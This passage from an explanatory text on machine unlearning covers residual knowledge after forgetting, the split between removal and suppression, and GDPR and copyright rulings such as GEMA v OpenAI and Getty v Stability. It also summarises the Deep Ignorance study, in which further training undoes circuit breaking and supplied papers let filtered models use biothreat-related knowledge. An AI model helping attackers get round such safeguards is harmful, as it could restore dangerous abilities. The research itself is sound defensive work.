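
Pr[the altered-weights model is right] / Pr[the retrained model is right],

where both probabilities are over random small changes to the image. A ratio above 1 means that the model that was supposed to forget still recognises the neighbourhood of the image better than a model that never saw it. With changes of about 0.03 on the researchers' scale, more than 7% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images had residual knowledge.

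Some of that 7% may be unrelated to forgetting, because two networks retrained with different seeds would also disagree about some altered images. The averages over the whole forget set are better evidence. They stayed well above 1 for methods that only trained further on the remaining data, much as they did for the original network. Hsu and colleagues also prove that disagreement near an image is unavoidable under certain conditions, but they assume that the two models disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. Most of those inputs would look like random noise, so the theorem may have little bearing on photographs.

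Their remedy trains the model to fail on slightly altered versions of the removed images while preserving its accuracy on the rest. This lowered the ratio to about 1 for very small changes and below 1 for larger ones. However, the network got 14.6% of the removed images wrong, compared with 9.5% for the retrained one. Hsu and colleagues consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable than one above it. That is reasonable if the danger is that a face-recognition system still accepts someone who has opted out, but an unusually low ratio is also a trace of the removed images.

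Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting an example when similar ones remain in the training data, in *Forgetting Similar Samples*. They built three image collections containing selected pictures and altered versions of them, and a fourth collection of questions and answers in which each selected item had 50 paraphrases. For the images, they reconstructed training pictures from the trained network and compared them with the originals. When they retrained without a selected picture or its altered versions, the reconstruction no longer resembled the picture. When they left the altered versions in, the reconstruction still looked much like the selected picture, even though the retrained network had never seen it.

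Language models behaved similarly. The researchers tried eight unlearning methods on a model with about one billion weights, removing one item at a time and then asking the paraphrased questions. With seven of the methods, the answers still matched the originals better than they had before the model trained on any of this material. The eighth method damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer properly. Leaving the paraphrases in the training data also made the selected item harder to remove.

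Xu and colleagues interpret this as a failure of unlearning, even when the method is retraining from scratch. By the definition at the start of this section, retraining can't fail, because whatever remains is what the model would have learned from the other examples anyway. The disagreement is about whether a request to forget covers only an example's own influence or also the content it shares with other examples. For images, one remedy they propose is that the company also remove the remaining pictures most similar to the forgotten one. If the person who uploaded the riverbank shots wanted only z_2 removed, this would probably delete the other four too. If a tourist withdrew a photograph taken from the viewing platform, it could delete hundreds of pictures that belong to other people.

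## Deciding what a model must forget

Before anyone can carry out a request to forget, or check the result, someone must choose what the model should forget. It could be a single example, a group of examples, a person, a fact, a style or an ability. If a tourist withdraws a photograph of the bridge, the company can delete that example and retrain. If the stranger at the railing objects to the same photograph, the company could blur one face and keep the rest. But the stranger's request concerns a person, who may also appear in the background of other people's pictures.

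The company also needs a way to judge whether it has met the request. It could compare the weights with those of a retrained model, test what the model produces, or check whether an outsider can detect that the model was trained on the data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates two goals that people often treat as one. *Removal* eliminates the effect of chosen training data on the weights. *Suppression* makes a model, or the software around it, less likely to produce certain outputs.

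Removing a document's influence on a model and preventing the model from producing the information in it are separate goals, and a company can achieve either one without the other. Suppose it retrains a language model without any document that contains a certain phone number. The new model has still learned the format of phone numbers and may produce that one. A filter can block the number, but it doesn't change the weights, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without the filter.

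Suppression can force the company to keep what somebody wants erased. To stop its generator from drawing the stranger, the company needs a filter that recognises the stranger's face, which probably means storing a picture or a numerical description of it. If the model behaves oddly on the removed examples, people can also work out which examples were removed, so hiding their content may conflict with hiding that the model was trained on them.

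The boundaries of the unit are often unclear too. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a company to remove images of them. The request could cover only pictures of that person alone, or also family photographs and pictures with the person in the background. Their other example is removing Spiderman. Deleting only the official images leaves pictures of people in Halloween costumes, while deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue removes far more than anyone wanted.

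This table gives a reasonable choice of unit and test for five purposes:

| Purpose | What must go | What may stay | Which test fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | The person's records, and details about them that someone could get out of the model | General patterns learned from many people | Attempts to extract the details, or to detect that the model trained on the records |
| Copyright | Copies of the protected work, whichever training examples they came from | Facts, ideas and other unprotected elements | Prompts designed to reproduce the work, followed by a comparison with the original |
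| Artistic style | The ability to imitate the artist on request | The artist's subjects and the wider genre | Prompts with and without the artist's name, judged by people who know the style |
| Mislabelled data | The effect of the wrong label | The rest of the record | Accuracy on new cases, compared with a model trained on the corrected labels |
| Dangerous knowledge | The ability to give useful help with a harmful task | Related harmless knowledge | Expert questions, repeated after further training and with relevant documents supplied |

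Mislabelled data is the easiest case. The hospital with the wrong sepsis labels wants accurate predictions, so a trace of the old label hardly matters if it never changes a prediction. Some laws treat correction separately from deletion. Bogen and colleagues cite a Virginia statute that requires companies to correct personal data. A developer could do this by retraining on the corrected record.

Style is harder because the company may have no legal duty to remove it. US copyright protects the particular expression in a work but not its ideas, so it usually doesn't protect an artist's general style. The artist may therefore need a contract, or a company willing to remove the style voluntarily. Even deleting all the artist's own pictures may not work, since the training data may include hundreds by imitators, and a generator seems able to learn a style from a few hundred pictures.

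### Personal data under the GDPR

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay on certain grounds, for example if the organisation processed the data unlawfully, or if the person has withdrawn consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data. There are exceptions, including some for research and tasks in the public interest. The article plainly covers a stored photograph of the stranger, but it doesn't mention trained models. Machine-learning researchers often assume that it covers models too, but Bogen and colleagues describe this as still very much up for debate.

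What a model must forget depends largely on whether the model itself contains personal data. In 2024 Ireland's data-protection regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* that it is not. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, even though the weights look nothing like the original records.

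For a model to count as anonymous, two things must both be very unlikely:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
- that queries would produce such data, whether or not the user intended it.

The European Data Protection Board considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is "insignificant". Regulators decide this case by case, on evidence that the developer supplies, and must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to provide information about people in its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

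This test measures what people can get out of a model, which is different from influence. A photograph of the stranger may have slightly improved how the generator draws railings, but that alone wouldn't make the model personal data. The test also doesn't require certainty, so an approximate method might pass it. But good average results are not enough, because the model may still have memorised a few people in detail.

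The opinion also considers what happens when a developer has used personal data unlawfully to train a model:

1. If the data remain in the model and the same developer goes on to use it, regulators judge case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful.
2. If another organisation uses the model, regulators should consider whether it checked properly that the developer hadn't broken the law.
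3. If the developer first makes the model anonymous, and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it. The original breach should not affect that use.

In the third case, the developer may keep anything general the model learned from the unlawful data. Regulators can still act against the original breach, and the EDPB leaves them to choose proportionate measures.

Erasing a person's records also doesn't prevent a model from making inferences about them. Bogen and colleagues describe a case where a developer removes all of one person's data but keeps the records of similar people. When a user supplies the person's address and other public details, the model combines them with what it learned from the others and reveals something about the person's health. Retraining without the person's records can't fix this, because the information doesn't come from those records.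 The removal may be enough to respect a withdrawn consent, but it doesn't keep the person's illness private.

When the EDPB adopted the opinion, it was planning further guidelines on anonymisation and on data scraping for generative AI. Porter and colleagues noted that the application of Article 17 to trained models was still legally untested in 2026.

### Whether weights contain copies

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it trained on.

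In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. It argued that simple prompts could make ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics word for word, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). On 11 November the court largely agreed. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, it found that the lyrics were reproducibly contained in versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT, and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law.

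Part of the reasoning concerned the probabilities the models gave to each token of the lyrics, which were often close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. Small differences in these probabilities greatly affect how often a model reproduces a passage exactly. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 99% and samples from its probabilities, it will reproduce a 100-token passage exactly about 37% of the time. At 90% per token, it will do so about once in 38,000 attempts.

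OpenAI relied on an exception in European law for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court applied the exception to the creation of training datasets but not to memorisation in the model. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages. It dismissed a separate claim that the chatbot had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

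The order covers the lyrics, whichever training documents they came from. Popular lyrics probably appear on many websites, so deleting one copy would do little to make the model forget them.

In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects that the court treated a side effect of training as copying. Wyczik argues that this stretches the meaning of "reproduction" too far and undermines the data-mining exception.

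Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London over photographs. The relevant claim was for *secondary* infringement, which concerns dealing in infringing copies, for example by importing them. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright. The High Court judge disagreed, holding that "an infringing copy must be a copy" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025). Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026) reports that, on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored any of Getty's works. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, exposing the model to infringing copies during training did not make it an infringing copy.

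The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* points out that Getty never argued that the model was, or included, a copy of its works, but that the law didn't require one. The London court therefore didn't have to decide, as the Munich court did, whether particular works could be recovered from the weights. The facts differed too. A language model may well store a song that appeared hundreds of times in its training data, while an image generator stores nothing recognisable of a photograph that appeared once. Researchers had already recovered 94 near-copies of training pictures from Stable Diffusion, so the finding about Getty's photographs doesn't show that Stable Diffusion's weights contain no copies.

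The OpenAI case is on appeal at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. On 31 July 2026, the lower court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, a company that generates music, in a case about six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". That judgment is not final either, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de. Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026) reports that whether the AI stores the songs was again a central question.

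The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 (The IPKat, *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*), and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

In another European case, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. If the court agrees, developers will have reason to suppress such answers whatever the courts decide about weights.

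### Retraining as evidence of copying

In US law, creating a similar work independently is a defence against a claim of copying. Bogen and colleagues argue that a company does not prove independent creation by retraining its model without the plaintiff's work and showing that the new model still produces something similar, because other training examples may contain copies of the work or material based on it.

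The image generator CommonCanvas can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, although its developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Those pictures included no unlicensed copyrighted images of the character, but they did include people's own photographs of him, for instance from Disney World. The absence of the official pictures therefore doesn't prove that the generator invented the character independently.

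The plaintiff's argument also has a weakness, because if retraining without the work changes the output, the cause may be the random choices in training. Averaging over many seeds would help, but someone would still have to find every copy and imitation of the work in the collection.

### Orders to delete the whole model

The FTC's settlement with Everalbum, the photo-app company, avoided these questions by requiring the company to delete whole models. It became final in 2021. The agency reached a similar settlement in 2022 with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over algorithms derived from data the company had collected from children without their parents' consent. It reached another in 2023 with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over algorithms developed with customers' facial images.

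These orders are fairly simple to check, because an inspector needs to know which models the company built with the data, but not how much any picture influenced them. The orders also take away the benefit of the misconduct, which is what disgorgement means in law. The American remedy differs from the EDPB's third case, in which a developer may keep using a model trained on unlawful data once the model is anonymous. Everalbum couldn't have kept its models by proving that nobody could extract a face from them.

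Deleting a model also destroys everything it learned from data that nobody objected to. That may be fair when a company built the model mainly from data it had no right to use, but it would be a strange response to one tourist's request. Bogen and colleagues consider requiring it an extreme reading of Article 17. And if the company has already trained a second model on the first one's outputs, deleting only the first may leave some of the data's influence in the second.

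### Dangerous knowledge

Some developers want a model to lack an ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The thing to forget is then an ability rather than a document or a person, and it is unclear which documents support it. Deleting the most alarming papers may achieve little if textbooks and reviews repeat their contents. Harmless documents can also be dangerous in combination, much as the ferry and bridge documents together revealed a date that neither contained. Bogen and colleagues note that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, but hardly anyone would want a model that knows no chemistry.

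In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how far removal can go by filtering the data before training. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For safety, they measured knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself.

The researchers used a deliberately crude filter. They had another language model list key terms from 24,453 papers on the subject, then removed every document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. In a less strict version, a classifier reviewed the documents removed from the final phase and restored many of them, reducing the share removed from that phase to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

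Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard four-option test, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 305 million tokens of the relevant papers, for about 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, added after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted far longer. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biological threats quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on a forbidden subject. The same training had no effect on the filtered models'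 scores. This suggests that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, while the filtered models had never acquired it.

But the filtered models could still use the knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another model, each based on the abstract of a paper. The filtered models did well once they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. An attacker with good documents may not need the model to remember anything. (The same property could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, since it could give the documents only to users it trusts.)

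Filtering seems to work less well for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities, because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text. If they are right, filtering works best for content that a model can't easily learn from the rest of the data.

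The study shows that removing documents can remove knowledge if the filter is broad enough, but not that a narrow filter would suffice. The researchers removed about one document in twelve from the main phase, including many harmless ones, and standard tests may not reveal everything the models lost. The models were also weak for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one scored 50% on the standard test. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the chemistry and biology that remain. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps are not a high barrier for a determined attacker, though collecting suitable documents might be. They put the cost of the papers and questions they used at more than $200,000.

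### Is approximate removal good enough?

Bogen and colleagues argue that neither removal nor suppression alone can achieve most legal aims. Removal doesn't control what a model produces, suppression leaves the data's influence in the weights, and neither controls what people do with an output. They want courts and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts toward a stated goal, and they doubt the technology will soon improve enough to justify asking for more.

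Achille and colleagues are more hopeful about approximate methods. They distinguish deterministic guarantees, under which the data has not affected the model, from probabilistic ones, under which its effect is statistically negligible. They argue that probabilistic guarantees, though weaker, can come close to deterministic ones in practice and may keep the model more useful. They also warn that frequent retraining would make most large systems "essentially unusable", because each new version behaves differently. California's privacy law limits the time available, giving companies 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90.

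Achille and colleagues also reject the idea that one method suits every purpose. The two papers differ mainly on how far to trust approximate removal once someone has stated the purpose.

Some legal standards require less than complete removal. The EDPB asks that the likelihood of extracting personal data from a model be insignificant, not that the data have no influence on it. In a 2019 case about Google's search results, the EU's highest court accepted measures that would at least "seriously discourage" users in Europe from reaching the links, and it did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. A developer could meet standards like these without retraining the model if tests were good enough to show that extraction is unlikely.

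The experimental evidence is more mixed. Even exact removal can leave the content behind. In experiments described earlier, altered versions of a removed picture were enough to reconstruct something like it, and a language model trained without the sentences that stated certain facts could still state many of them. These results support Bogen and colleagues' warning about outputs. *Deep Ignorance* shows that broad removal can work, but it filtered the data before training, so it is weak evidence about methods that alter a finished model. Circuit breaking, which does alter a finished model, failed much sooner.

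How much such a failure matters depends on why the model must forget. The previous section described an altered image classifier that relearned its removed pictures much faster than a retrained one. Repeating that test requires already having the pictures, so fast relearning alone doesn't reveal a patient's X-ray to a stranger. Fast relearning is much more serious for dangerous knowledge, because an attacker with a few relevant documents might recover knowledge that those documents don't contain.
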